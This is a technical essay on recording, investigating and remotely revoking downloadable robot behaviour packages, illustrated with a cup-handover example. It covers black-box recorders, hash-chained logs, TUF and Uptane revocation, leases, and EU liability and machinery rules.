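*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft standard for a robot data recorder. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect the robot. Records can include requested and actual joint positions, sensor readings, and each decision with the reason for it. When the storage is full, new records overwrite the oldest.

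The draft would need changes to suit downloaded behaviours. It has no field for the package or its version, although manufacturers can define extra fields. All the motor and sensor fields are optional. The suggested interval for motor data is two seconds, in which a hand moving at 0.4 metres a second travels 80 cm. Each record has a checksum that can catch accidental damage, but anyone who alters a record can compute a new checksum.

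In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) tested a black box by staging accidents with volunteers. A man wearing a powered exoskeleton got into a scuffle with a colleague, who fell. Later the man was lifting boxes alone when one fell on him. Two investigators who did not know the script interviewed the witnesses and read the black box's log, which stored 12 readings once a second.

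The log showed every reading dropping to zero at the time of the second accident. The investigators concluded that the exoskeleton had lost power, a failure the researchers had planned. They could not establish whether the man had pushed his colleague. The log showed no arm movement during the scuffle, but an unplanned fault had stopped it from recording the muscle-sensor data. A recorder should raise an alarm as soon as an input goes missing, so that people notice the gap before an accident.

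*Deploying Robots in Everyday Environments* (2022) describes a working recorder that runs on a Raspberry Pi, a small, low-cost computer. A configuration file lists the robot's data sources, which makes the recorder easier to move to another robot.

ROS 2 already includes recording software, *Rosbag2*, with a snapshot mode that works like the motion buffer. It keeps recent messages in memory, up to a limit in seconds or bytes, and saves them when another program sends a request. If the safety layer requests a save 20 seconds after a contact, a 60-second buffer will cover the 40 seconds before the contact and the 20 seconds after it.

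Rosbag2 receives its own copy of each message, which may not match what the robot's other programs received. Yu and colleagues connected two laptops and deliberately dropped 10% of the network packets between them. The recorder and the real receiver lost similar numbers of messages, but mostly different ones. The recording showed only 9% of the receiver's losses. The log could therefore contain a stop command that the robot's arm never received.

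The extra copies also take up network capacity. On a nearly full connection, the receiver lost no messages without the recorder and 75.5% with it. Yu and colleagues' tool avoids both problems by reading the receiver's copy from the network. But it relies on unencrypted messages, so it would probably stop working if the operator turned on encryption in SROS2. For commands, it is simpler for the safety layer to record what it receives and what it sends to the motors.

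Compression can also make a recording slow to close. In ground tests for a spacecraft experiment, *Learning in Orbit* (2026) found that a compressed 5 GB ROS 2 recording took about ten minutes to close. Small or uncompressed files closed almost immediately, so a robot should record short, uncompressed files and compress them later.

### Making changes visible with a hash chain

In a hash chain, each log entry contains the hash of the entry before it. Li computes the hash of entry number i as

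hᵢ = SHA256(v, i, hᵢ₋₁, uᵢ)

where v is the version of the log format, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous entry's hash and uᵢ is the content of the new entry.

If somebody changes the force in entry 20417 from 19 newtons to 14, the entry no longer matches its own hash. If they also recompute the hash, the new hash won't match the copy in entry 20418. If they delete the entry instead, the numbering has a gap and entry 20418 contains the hash of a missing entry.

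Li tested this on logs from 103 simulated runs of Unitree's G1. In separate trials, Li altered an entry, deleted one from the middle, swapped two adjacent entries or duplicated one. The software detected all 412 changes, but like the install gate's perfect scores, this result follows from the design. The chain increased storage by 1.7%.

The prototype's speed is a bigger concern. It rechecks the whole log before adding each entry, so writing 500 entries one at a time took 52 seconds. After a month at 480 entries a day, adding one entry would take about six seconds. Software that stores the last hash it verified would avoid this.

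An attacker who controls the robot can alter entry 20417 and recompute every later hash, or cut off the end of the log. Either way, the remaining chain is consistent. Detecting this requires a copy of the latest hash and entry number that the attacker can't reach. The 900 well-connected robots can send theirs every hour, which leaves at most an hour of entries open to undetected changes. The 100 robots that connect once a week would leave a week of entries open, covering 336 handovers per robot, so a server at each site should collect their hashes more often.

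Changing the key after each entry protects the log further. The robot authenticates an entry with a secret key, computes the next key from that key and then erases the old one. An intruder who takes over the robot at noon can't forge the morning's entries, because the robot has already erased the keys used for them. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) traces such schemes to work by Schneier and Kelsey in 1999 and warns that they require careful key management.

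The operator shouldn't be the only one holding the outside copy. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) makes this point about Amazon's cloud logs, whose integrity checks require trust in Amazon even when Amazon is a party to the dispute. A café whose robot has scalded a customer is also a party to any dispute over the injury. The robot maker or an insurer could receive the hashes too, since a hash takes only 32 bytes and doesn't contain the log entry.

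A hash chain can't show that an entry is missing if the robot never wrote it. If an intruder stops the recorder just before an accident, the chain will still be valid but will end early. Writing a routine entry every minute makes such a gap noticeable.

The chain also preserves false sensor readings. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) explains that SROS2 protects messages in transit but doesn't establish that they match the robot's physical state. If a faulty wrist sensor always reports 3 newtons, the log will contain a valid record of 3 newtons. Investigators can compare the reading with the motor currents, which give a separate, rougher estimate of the force.

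### Why the live version may not be the cause

If all 1,000 robots run version 1.4 of cup-handover, that version will be running during every handover accident, including one in which a visitor bumped the robot's arm.

A wet cup or a worn finger pad can change a robot's behaviour while every software version stays the same. Keeping the planner fixed therefore doesn't always make the cause of a change clear, although Qin and colleagues argue in their study of skill updates that it does, because only a module's version can have changed. Labels can also mislead. The documentation described the system's four modules as handling different phases of a task, but each was a policy for the whole task and they took turns on a timer, so an investigator who trusted the labels would have looked for the fault in the wrong place.

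A better test of whether the update caused the accident is to feed the saved sensor readings to versions 1.3 and 1.4, changing nothing else, and compare the commands. If both versions produce the same commands, the update probably didn't cause the accident, although a fault that both share might have. The comparison is valid only until the commands differ, because a different movement would have changed what the camera recorded next. After that, engineers need a simulator or a real robot with a dummy hand.

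This works only if the robot saved everything the policy received, including the images and any random numbers. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) likewise says that reconstructing an incident requires the model's complete inputs.

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) automates the test for groups of robots and AI agents. Each participant signs its commands and lists the earlier messages it acted on. After an accident, the software removes commands, reruns the events and checks whether the accident still happens. It also handles accidents with two sufficient causes. Suppose cup-handover lets go too early just as a navigation package drives the robot away, and either mistake alone would have spilled the tea. A test that removed only one mistake at a time would find neither package responsible, because the tea would still spill. Audita gives each package a responsibility of ½.

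Du and Chen built simulated accidents modelled on 42 public records of real ones. In 300 cases where nobody was at fault, Audita blamed nobody. Language models acting as judges named a culprit in every run, even though their instructions offered "NONE" as an answer. The main model, Qwen2.5-72B, is now old, and newer models may do better. Still, an operator shouldn't give a log to a chatbot and accept its choice of culprit.

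Audita's perfect scores on these accidents are less impressive than they look, because the researchers also used exact reruns to determine the correct answers. Exact reruns are impossible in a real kitchen with a person in it. Audita also can't detect influences that weren't recorded, such as the visitor's bump.

The verdicts on who was culpable depend on what each party was supposed to do. When Du and Chen kept the facts the same and changed only these duties, the verdict changed in 69.8% of cases. The operator, publisher and robot maker should therefore write down their duties before an accident, including, for example, who must check that the person-detection monitor is on.

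### Privacy and access

The images that investigators need for a rerun may also show someone's face, their bedroom or the medicines on their table. Even without video, the event log shows when a person is at home, and the force readings could reveal a tremor. In a hospital, the robot may film patients and visitors who have no agreement with its operator.

The EU's rules for vehicle event recorders exclude audio and video from event data (EUR-Lex). A robot store could exclude them too, but then nobody could rerun an image-based policy on the images it received. A reasonable compromise is to encrypt the video, save it only if an incident occurs and keep it at the site.

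*Data security is the foundation of trust in physical AI* (Fankhauser, 2026) recommends blurring faces and removing voices before data leaves a customer's site, and using separate encryption keys for each customer. The advice is sound, though it is partly a sales argument, because Fankhauser runs ANYbotics, which sells inspection robots. The site should keep the original video until any investigation ends, because a policy may react differently to a blurred face.

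The operator can delete video without invalidating the hash chain, because the log contains only the video's hash. The log should refer to patients by random identifiers rather than hashed names, because anyone with a list of patients could hash every name and look for a match.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it if an investigation requires. For cup-handover, the operator might delete saved video after 90 days unless someone has reported an injury. Access could work as follows:

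| Reader | Access |
|---|---|
| Injured person | Log entries and video of their own accident |
| Operator | Event log; video only for a stated reason |
| Publisher and robot maker | Motion data relevant to their part, normally without video |
| Platform | Incident summary |
| Independent investigator | All relevant records, including the original video |

The system should also log every access. In comments on the US rule for cars, an IEEE group warned that outsiders could use a car's diagnostic port to read or delete crash data. It wanted encrypted keys that would block outsiders while still giving the owner access. Owner access isn't enough for robots, because the injured person may be a patient or a guest.

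### Pooling incident reports

A fault that occurs once in a million handovers would appear about every three weeks in the example fleet. If three platforms with fleets of this size all list the package, their combined reports would include about one case a week. The platforms will recognise the pattern only if the reports identify the package by its hash, since each platform may list it under a different name.

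Rules for driverless cars offer a model for reporting what downloaded robot behaviours do in use. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted rules that require manufacturers to monitor and report how their vehicles perform on the road, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The draft called for reports of "critical and significant occurrences", as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* explains. Robot stores don't appear to have a shared scheme like this.

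Incident reporting could start with a short report that gives the hashes of the package and its base model, the robot model and firmware, what happened, how serious it was and whether the safety layer intervened. The report can leave out names, video and addresses. Near misses are worth reporting too, because they are more common than injuries and often have the same causes.

Each platform should also report how many times its robots performed the behaviour. Ten incidents in 10 million handovers is a much better record than two in 100,000, but it looks worse without the totals, which would put platforms that report honestly at a disadvantage. An independent body could combine the reports and remove duplicates, since the operator and the robot maker may both report the same accident. If both include the hash of the robot's log entry, the body can match the reports without learning who was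 hurt.

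## Removing a dangerous package from robots in use

Suppose three operators report in one week that version 1.4.0 of cup-handover has squeezed somebody's fingers against the cup. The platform can take the version off its list in seconds, but this only prevents new installations, and 1,000 robots already have a copy. To stop those, the platform has to revoke the version, which means declaring that nobody should trust it any longer and making the robots act on the declaration. The work goes in this order:

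1. Receive the report, if possible with the package's hash and the robot's log entry.
2. Decide whether the evidence justifies action.
3. Choose what to revoke: one version, the whole package or the publisher's key.
4. Notify the robots.
5. Bring any handover in progress to a safe state.
6. Confirm that each robot has disabled the package.
7. Tell the operators what happened and what to do next.
8. Restore an earlier version or supply a replacement.

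### Removals by other stores

Google first deleted apps from people's phones remotely in June 2010. A security researcher had published two free apps under misleading descriptions and then withdrawn them from the store himself. Google deleted the remaining copies from several hundred phones (Pell, 2010, *Google remotely wipes apps off Android phones*). Cannings (2010), in *Exercising Our Remote Application Removal Feature*, described remote removal as a tool for emergencies but acknowledged that these two apps were not designed to do harm and could not read private data.

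A real emergency followed in March 2011, when malware called DroidDream turned up in apps on Google's store. Weintraub's *Google to throw the kill switch on malicious apps* (2011) reported that Google took the first apps off the store within minutes of hearing about them. Google announced the clean-up of phones only later that week, telling owners to expect an email within 72 hours. A researcher at the security company ESET complained to LinuxInsider that the delay gave the malware "plenty of time to steal lots of information". Engadget's *Google flips Android kill switch, destroys a batch of malicious apps* (2011) cites a count of 58 apps and 260,000 phones, though Google would not give its own number, according to SC Magazine's *Google remotely killing Android malware*.

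Google had to delete the DroidDream apps and also install a program that undid their damage, because the apps had used a flaw in Android to gain deeper access to the phone. A robot package could likewise change a speed limit or add a trusted key before anyone removes it, so after removing a package, the platform should compare the robot's settings and firmware with known good copies.

The best-documented mistaken removal involved Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, which automatically uninstalls any extension that the company puts on a block list, as Microsoft's *Extension runtime security* explains. On 26 February 2025 Microsoft removed Material Theme, which changes the editor's colours and had 3,927,094 installations, according to SC Media's *VS Code theme with nearly 4M installs removed*. Two outside researchers had reported malicious code in the theme, and Microsoft's own researchers had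 confirmed it. In fact, the theme contained an outdated software component and code that was deliberately hard to read, but nothing harmful. Microsoft restored it two weeks later and apologised, as SC Media's *Microsoft restores VS Code theme flagged as malicious* reports. The developer said that nobody at Microsoft had contacted him and that he could have removed the component "in 30 seconds".

A Tesla recall is a precedent for removing a dangerous behaviour from machines that move. In January 2022 Tesla agreed to recall 53,822 cars in the United States because its driver-assistance software could let them roll slowly through stop signs. Tesla disabled the behaviour with a software update, which it planned to start sending in early February, so no owner had to visit a garage. Two weeks would be too long for cup-handover, because the fleet would perform 672,000 handovers in that time and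 a fault that occurs once in 10,000 would occur about 67 times.

### Who may order a removal, and on what evidence

The example fleet performs 2,000 handovers an hour, so that fault would appear about once every five hours while people discuss what to do. If the platform stops cup-handover by mistake, on the other hand, most people can pick up their own cup for a day. It makes sense to allow a temporary pause on thin evidence and to require much more for a permanent revocation. One possible set of rules would be:

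| Order | Who can give it | Evidence | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause on one operator's robots | That operator | Any concern | As long as the operator wants |
| Pause on all robots | One engineer on call at the platform | One credible report of injury, or a log entry showing excessive force | 24 hours, unless a second party extends it |
| Revoke a version or package | Any two of the platform, the robot maker and an independent laboratory | The fault reproduced, or matching logs from two robots | Permanent, subject to appeal |
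| Revoke a publisher's key | Any two of the same three, after trying to reach the publisher | Evidence of theft or deliberate harm | Permanent for that key |

Suppose each of the three parties has an 80% chance of answering a call within 15 minutes at night. At least one will answer 99% of the time, at least two 90% of the time, and all three only 51% of the time. A rule that required all three to agree would therefore often leave a dangerous package running until morning.

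The publisher should have a chance to explain but no veto. In the first months of 2025, Microsoft (2025) reviewed 136 extensions for malicious code and removed 110, so about one in five stayed up. The Material Theme case also shows that a second approval adds little if the second party mostly confirms the first party's findings, so the robot maker and the laboratory should each reproduce the squeeze on their own robot, using a dummy hand.

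### Choosing what to revoke

Revoking a single version by its hash is enough when an honest publisher has made a mistake in one release. If every version of cup-handover squeezes fingers, the platform should revoke the whole package. It should revoke the publisher's key only if somebody has stolen the key or the publisher has done harm deliberately, because revoking a key also blocks the publisher's sound packages. When Microsoft banned the developer of Material Theme, it removed all his extensions, which had 13,177,186 installations in total, more than three times as many as the theme alone.

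Revoking only the packages confirmed as malicious can also leave an attacker in place. In April 2026 researchers found 73 extensions that imitated legitimate ones on Open VSX, another store for VS Code extensions, but had confirmed only six as malicious. Removing just those six would have left 67 that looked harmless but were apparently meant to attract users before a later update made them malicious, according to The Hacker News (2026).

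In 2015, honest developers released infected apps because they had used a compromised development tool. According to the NCSC, Apple removed every infected app and asked the developers to rebuild their apps with a clean copy of the tool and resubmit them. A robot store should do the same if it finds a poisoned dataset or base model. Each publisher of an affected package could then retrain and submit a new version under the same key.

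### Stopping the robot and confirming the removal

A robot may receive a revocation notice while it is handing someone a cup, so the notice should specify whether the robot may finish the handover or must stop at once. Finishing is safer if the fault is that the robot sometimes walks to the wrong room. If the fault makes the robot squeeze too hard, the safety layer should loosen the grip and bring the robot to its safe state.

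Replacing files can wait a little longer. The standard for Uptane, a system for securing software updates in cars, says a car's computer should install an update only in suitable conditions, such as when the car is parked. A humanoid should replace files only when it is not touching anyone, carrying anything or relying on the package for balance.

The robot should move the withdrawn files to a folder from which nothing can run instead of deleting them, because investigators may need the exact weights to replay an accident. The install gate also needs to refuse the revoked hash from then on, or someone could reinstall cup-handover from a USB stick or a copy on the site's server.

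To confirm the removal, the platform can borrow another part of Uptane. In Uptane, each computer in a car signs a report of its installed software, including the file's name, length and hashes, the latest time it can verify and any attack it has detected. The report also contains a number that changes every time, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. If 897 robots have sent such a report two hours after the withdrawal, the platform should show the other 103 as unconfirmed, and someone should start phoning their sites. If an attacker may control a robot, its report can't be trusted and someone has to inspect the machine.

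Huli (2025) recounts in *VSCode Material Theme is not a malware* that when VS Code removed Material Theme, users were told only that the editor had uninstalled an extension "which was reported to be problematic". An operator whose robots run cup-handover needs to know which version the platform has withdrawn, what it did to people, which robot models are affected, whether to inspect the robots' hands and what the robots should do instead.

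Rolling back to version 1.3 would stop the robot from squeezing people's fingers, but that version sometimes lets go of the cup too early, which would spill the tea. An install gate with a minimum version of 1.4 would also block it. Software that rolls back automatically when performance drops should check the revocation list before choosing a version. Until the publisher has a corrected version ready for staged release, the robot could put the cup on a table for the person to pick up.

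### Lists, certificates and leases

| Mechanism | How it works | A robot that is offline |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation list | The platform signs a list of revoked hashes and keys, and the robot checks it before each run | Keeps using its old list |
| Short-lived certificate | The publisher's right to sign expires within minutes or days, and the platform can decline to renew it | Keeps running packages signed earlier |
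| Lease | The robot's permission to run a package expires unless the robot renews it | Stops when the lease runs out |
| Signed update metadata | The platform signs a list of current packages with an expiry date | Can detect that the list is out of date |

A revocation list can target a single version of a package, and it is small (a thousand SHA-256 hashes take 32 kB). But it works only if the robot receives it, so an attacker who can block the robot's connection can keep a revoked package running indefinitely unless the list has an expiry date.

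Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them. After an incident in 2025, Open VSX shortened the default lifetime of the tokens that publishers use to upload extensions, according to the Eclipse Foundation's *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025). Expiring credentials do not disable packages that are already on robots. A Sigstore signature stays valid after its certificate expires, because the public log shows that the publisher signed while the certificate was valid. A platform that relies on such certificates still needs a revocation list or a lease to withdraw cup-handover.

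Of the four methods, only a lease can stop an installed package without a message reaching the robot. It requires a clock that an attacker can't set back, and the robot should not begin a handover it can't finish before the lease ends.

### TUF's four roles

The Update Framework (TUF) divides the signing of update information among four roles, so an attacker who steals one role's keys can do only limited damage.

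| Role | What its signed file contains | Where the keys are |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys that robots should trust for every role | Offline |
| Targets | Hashes and sizes of the packages that robots may install | Offline |
| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets file | Offline |
| Timestamp | The hash of the latest snapshot file | Online |

To withdraw cup-handover 1.4.0, the platform's staff sign a new targets file that leaves it out, then a new snapshot file that records the new targets file's version number. A server then signs a new timestamp file containing the snapshot's hash. When a robot checks for updates, it downloads the small timestamp file first. If the hash has changed, the robot fetches the snapshot and targets files, checks their signatures and finds that 1.4.0 is no longer listed. The snapshot file prevents an attacker from combining an old list of one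 publisher's packages with a new list of another's.

An attacker between the robot and the platform can't forge these files but could mount a freeze attack by repeatedly sending old ones, whose signatures are genuine. TUF counters this with an expiry date in each file. The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* explains that the timestamp file has a short life and that the server frequently signs a new one. If the file lasts 24 hours, the robot will find within a day that the latest one it can get has expired. It then abandons the update and reports a possible freeze attack. The robot knows that its information is out of date but can't tell from the old file what it has missed.

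TUF controls which files a robot downloads, so on its own it would not stop an installed copy of cup-handover from running. The operator has to add two rules to the rest of the robot's software: the robot must not start a package that is no longer listed in the targets file, and it must not start a grade 3 package without an unexpired timestamp. Under the second rule, a robot that cannot get a new timestamp can no longer start grade 3 packages once its current one expires.

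The timestamp key is the easiest to steal because it is online. The specification calls the risk from its theft minimal, which is fair for malware installation but not for revocation. A thief who also controls the robot's connection could keep signing new timestamps for an old snapshot file, and the robot would not notice until the snapshot expired. A snapshot valid for a year could therefore delay a revocation by up to a year. The snapshot file should also expire within days, even though someone would then have to use an offline key that often.

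TUF also has procedures for other stolen keys. Holders of the targets keys can delegate trust to a publisher for that publisher's packages alone. If the publisher's key is stolen, they can end this trust by signing a new targets file without the delegation. To replace a stolen key in any of the four roles, holders of the root keys sign a new root file. When the root keys themselves change, enough holders of the old keys and enough holders of the new keys must sign the file. A robot that has been offline through three root file changes downloads the three files in order and checks each against the one before.

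A thief might also publish a snapshot file with very high version numbers, so that the robot would reject the platform's next genuine revocation as a rollback to an older file. Robots using TUF recover by deleting their saved timestamp and snapshot files whenever the root role replaces the keys for either.

### Why cars needed two repositories

A car contains many small computers, called electronic control units, that run parts such as the brakes and door locks. They differ in memory and computing power, many have no clock, and few connect directly to the outside. Two cars of the same model may need different software. Uptane's designers started from TUF but concluded that they could not apply it directly to these computers.

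*Secure Over-the-Air Updates* (2017), a presentation by Advanced Telematic Systems, which built update systems for carmakers, describes a trade-off in how manufacturers sign updates. If a manufacturer signs everything with one online key, it can give each car its own instructions, but anyone who breaks into the server can install malware. If it uses one offline key, a break-in does much less harm, but the manufacturer can't quickly block one faulty version or choose different updates for different cars.

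Uptane therefore has two repositories. The Image repository lists every genuine piece of software, uses offline keys, and is controlled by people, who change it fairly rarely. The Director repository uses online keys. It looks up what each car contains, selects the software that car should install, and can block a version at once. A computer that performs full verification installs software only if both repositories list it with the same hashes.

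The Director could therefore withdraw version 1.4.0 of cup-handover within minutes, without anyone fetching an offline key from a safe. A thief with the Director's keys could withdraw good packages or choose packages that don't work together, but could not add a malicious package, because the Image repository would not list it. Weaker computers may perform only partial verification, which checks a single signature from the Director, but a humanoid's safety controller should never rely on partial verification alone.

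Uptane assumes that a carmaker decides for all its cars. *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* objects that one robot site may use machines from several makers, packages from many publishers and rules from its own regulator. But the Director doesn't have to belong to the manufacturer. Advanced Telematic Systems suggests that a fleet manager could run one. A robot operator could do the same, while the platform runs the Image repository.

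### Removing keys by hand

The federated design has no revocation list, so an operator has to delete a stolen key from the folder of trusted keys on every server. For large fleets, the researchers propose a revocation list that fleet-management software would distribute.

Suppose the 1,000 robots were spread over 200 sites, each with its own server, and an engineer needed 15 minutes to reach each server and delete the key. The work would take 50 hours, or more than three eight-hour days for two engineers. Until they finished, a thief with the key could publish new packages that servers that still had it would accept. The thief couldn't replace an existing version, because the registry never allows this.

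Deleting the key also doesn't affect copies already on robots, because the gate runs only at installation. An operator who uses this design for grade 3 packages should at least add a check for revoked hashes before each run.

### How many handovers take place after the withdrawal

Even a perfect revocation system has to reach the robots, and in the example fleet 900 make contact every hour but 100 only once a week. If the platform withdraws cup-handover at a random moment and the contacts are spread evenly over time, a robot waits on average half the interval between contacts:

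- Hourly robots: 900 robots × 2 handovers an hour × 0.5 hours = 900 handovers
- Weekly robots: 100 × 2 × 84 = 16,800 handovers
- Total: 17,700 handovers

The weekly robots are a tenth of the fleet but account for 95% of the handovers after withdrawal. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 handovers would occur about 1.8 times on average.

Now suppose the package has a 24-hour lease that each robot renews whenever it contacts the platform. Nothing changes for the hourly robots, which still perform about 900 handovers. A weekly robot has a valid lease for only one day in seven, so about 100 ÷ 7, or 14.3, of them have one at the moment of withdrawal. On average, these leases have 12 hours left:

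- Weekly robots: 14.3 × 2 × 12 = 343 handovers
- Total: 900 + 343 = 1,243 handovers

The total falls by 93%. But the weekly robots can't use the package on the other six days, so they lose 28,800 of their 33,600 handovers a week even when nothing is wrong with the package.

A longer lease is a compromise. For N robots that perform r handovers an hour and make contact every T hours, a lease of L hours, no longer than T, gives

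expected handovers after withdrawal = N × r × L² ÷ (2T)

Because L is squared, halving the lease cuts the handovers after withdrawal to a quarter but the usable time only to half.

| Lease | Share of the week that weekly robots can use the package | Handovers after withdrawal, weekly robots | Handovers after withdrawal, whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 14% | 343 | 1,243 |
| 3 days | 43% | 3,086 | 3,986 |
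| 7 days | 100% | 16,800 | 17,700 |

A seven-day lease stops a robot that misses its weekly contact, though it doesn't improve the average. Leases also protect the robots that make contact hourly. If an attacker cut those robots off and they had no lease, they would keep running the withdrawn package until somebody noticed.

Connecting the robots more often would work better than any of these leases. If staff connected each weekly robot through a phone once a day, the expected total would fall to 900 + 100 × 2 × 12, or 3,300 handovers, and a lease slightly longer than a day would let the robots work all week. The platform could also telephone the sites. If staff then switched the package off on the 100 weekly robots an average of four hours after the withdrawal, the total would be 1,700.

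If a site can do neither, I would not install cup-handover on its robot. A recorded nod on a desktop robot does not need a lease.

### The case against remote removal

Owners may resent someone else deleting behaviours from a robot they paid for. Weintraub noted that phone owners could avoid Google's removals only by staying out of range, and recalled the anger when Amazon deleted books from customers' Kindles over a copyright claim. Engadget found it ironic that Google closed one backdoor by using its own. Remote removal also raises a privacy concern, because a platform that can remove a package from a robot must have some record of which robots have it.

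Owners have a good case for keeping a package that endangers nobody else. If the platform withdraws a grade 0 or grade 1 package, the owner should see a warning and be able to keep it. The case for keeping cup-handover is much weaker, because it can hurt a guest or a patient.

A platform could also remove packages for reasons unrelated to safety, such as an unpaid bill, a licence dispute or a government order to disable robots in another country. Leases make this easier, because the platform only has to stop renewing them. One remedy is to require a signed, public reason in every revocation notice. Robots would act automatically on notices about injuries or stolen keys. The operator would decide whether to act on the others, and could renew leases from a local server. A dishonest platform might label a licence dispute as a safety problem, but it would have to do so in public and get a second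 party to sign.

Appeals must be quick to be useful. Material Theme's developer waited two weeks. A robot store could promise a ruling within three working days by someone who took no part in the original decision, and publish the result.

A stolen removal key is more dangerous if it can do more than remove packages. Oberheide (2010) showed in *Remote Kill and Install on Google Android* that the connection Google used to delete apps also carried the commands to install them. A robot store should have one set of keys that can only disable packages and another, kept offline, that approves new ones. A thief with the removal keys could then stop 48,000 handovers a day but could not make a robot do anything new. Requiring two signatures for a permanent revocation makes it harder for a thief to stop those handovers. The one-person pause remains open to abuse, which is a reason to limit it to 24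 hours and prevent the same person from renewing it.

The hardest objection to revoking a package concerns people who depend on the robot. Someone who can't lift a glass may rely on cup-handover for water, and a revocation at ten in the evening could leave them without a drink until morning. For that person, a one-in-10,000 risk of squeezed fingers may well be the lesser danger. The operator should arrange a substitute before installing the package, such as a carer on call or a cup with a long straw on a fixed holder. If the substitute fails, the platform could allow cup-handover to continue for that person while a carer stands beside the robot with a hand on the stop button.

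## Who is legally responsible for a downloaded behaviour

If the cup-handover package breaks a guest's finger in an EU café, the guest can probably claim compensation from the package's publisher, and also from the robot maker if the package came from the maker's own store. Neither claim requires the guest to show that anyone was careless. The café is liable mainly for its own mistakes, such as ignoring a withdrawal notice, but installing the package could also make the café the robot's legal manufacturer.

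Several of the relevant EU laws are only now taking effect:

| Law | What starts | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting of exploited vulnerabilities | 11 September 2026 |
| Revised Product Liability Directive | Compensation rules for products that reach the market after this date | 9 December 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation | Safety requirements, records and rules on modification | 20 January 2027 |
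| Cyber Resilience Act | Secure design and security updates | 11 December 2027 |
| Machinery Regulation | Extra requirements for high-risk AI | By 2 August 2028 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set the last date by delaying the AI Act's rules for AI in regulated products by a year. It also changed those rules so that they no longer apply directly to machinery. It did not change the start date of the Machinery Regulation, as IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* confirms. According to TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the old machinery rules apply to robots that reach the market through 19 January 2027, and the new rules replace them the next day with no overlap.

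### The injured person's claim

The revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, whether it comes inside a robot or as a download. The guest has to prove that the package or the robot was defective, that they were injured, and that the defect caused the injury.

The publisher is liable as the manufacturer of the package. The robot maker is also liable if the package made the robot defective and was within the maker's control. Control includes authorising or consenting to someone else supplying the software. A maker that lists cup-handover in its own store has probably consented. UniStore appears to be such a store, since CnTechPost describes it as Unitree's official platform. Merely leaving a USB port open is not consent, because the directive's preamble excludes makers that only make the connection technically possible.

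If both companies are liable, the guest can collect the full amount from either. If the robot maker is outside the EU, the guest can claim from the importer.

An independent platform through which consumers buy from traders can also be liable if it can't name a responsible company within a month of the injured person's request. This gives platforms a financial reason to check publishers' identities. The directive doesn't cover free, open-source software supplied outside a business, so a hobbyist who shares a free dance is normally safe from such claims, but a robot maker that builds the dance into its product can still face them.

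Manufacturers can usually defend themselves by showing that the defect arose after the sale. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software they still control or from a missing safety update. The publisher of cup-handover therefore can't ignore a known fault in version 1.4. But if it supplies a fix and the owner doesn't install it, the publisher has a good defence.

In many EU countries, a manufacturer can escape liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. A publisher might use this defence for a backdoor whose trigger no test revealed. The guest could reply that researchers have known for years how to poison robot data, so the publisher should have checked its demonstrations. Courts haven't settled how the defence applies to learned policies.

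A court can order a defendant to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the defendant refuses. But the café may hold the robot's log without being a defendant, in which case the guest would depend on national court rules to get it.

### When the installer becomes the manufacturer

Legal responsibility includes safety compliance as well as compensation. The European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) requires the manufacturer to ensure that the robot meets safety requirements before anyone uses it. Anyone who makes a "substantial modification" takes over the manufacturer's duties for the modified machine.

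A modification can be purely digital. It is substantial if all of the following are true:

1. It happens after the robot has reached the market or entered service.
2. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
3. It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
4. It makes certain new protection necessary: either guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

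Applied to a robot that a business uses, the test might give these results:

| Installation | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| Recorded nod that adds no danger | No |
| Cup-handover, covered by the robot maker's risk assessment | No, because the maker foresaw it |
| Cup-handover, not foreseen, but safe within the robot's existing limits | Probably not |
| Cup-handover, not foreseen, which needs a pressure-sensing glove connected to the safety controller | Yes |
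| Package for carrying heavy trays, not foreseen, which needs a counterweight to stop the robot from tipping over | Yes |

Advisers disagree about the fourth condition. Nemko Digital, part of a certification group, describes an unforeseen change as substantial if it affects compliance, for example by creating a new hazard. On that reading, almost any unforeseen grade 3 package would count. Under Euronorm's *The new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the change must also require the new protective measures. The final text supports Euronorm's reading. Nemko's broader reading is closer to the Commission's 2021 proposal, which based its definition on compliance with the safety requirements (EU Monitor, *Legal provisions of COM(2021)202*).

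The narrower test leaves a gap. If a package adds a danger that a warning sign or staff training can control, installing the package isn't a substantial modification and nobody has to repeat the conformity assessment. But the test depends on which protective devices the change requires, so an operator can't avoid it by leaving one out.

It is also unclear what a robot maker has to foresee. A company that opens a store expects owners to install packages. But the regulation's preamble requires the maker's risk assessment to address future software that the maker foresees, and an assessment that covers dancing is of little use for judging the risks of hot drinks. An operator should ask whether the maker's assessment covers cup-handover by name, or at least covers handing objects to people. If it does, one assessment by the maker can settle the question for all 1,000 robots.

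The original CE marking, the manufacturer's mark that a product meets EU requirements, doesn't cover a robot that has been substantially modified, though the modification doesn't cancel the marking. The café would have to assess the risks, prepare technical documentation, declare on its own responsibility that the robot complies, and add a new marking. It could skip tests of unaffected machines in the same assembly. In most cases it could do the assessment without an outside body, but it would need information about the policy that only the publisher has. Most cafés should refuse a package that puts them in this position.

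The regulation also doesn't settle who "carries out" the modification when the publisher writes the package, the platform delivers it and the café presses the button to install it. The café is the obvious answer if it chose the package. If the platform installs an update automatically, the case against the platform is stronger.

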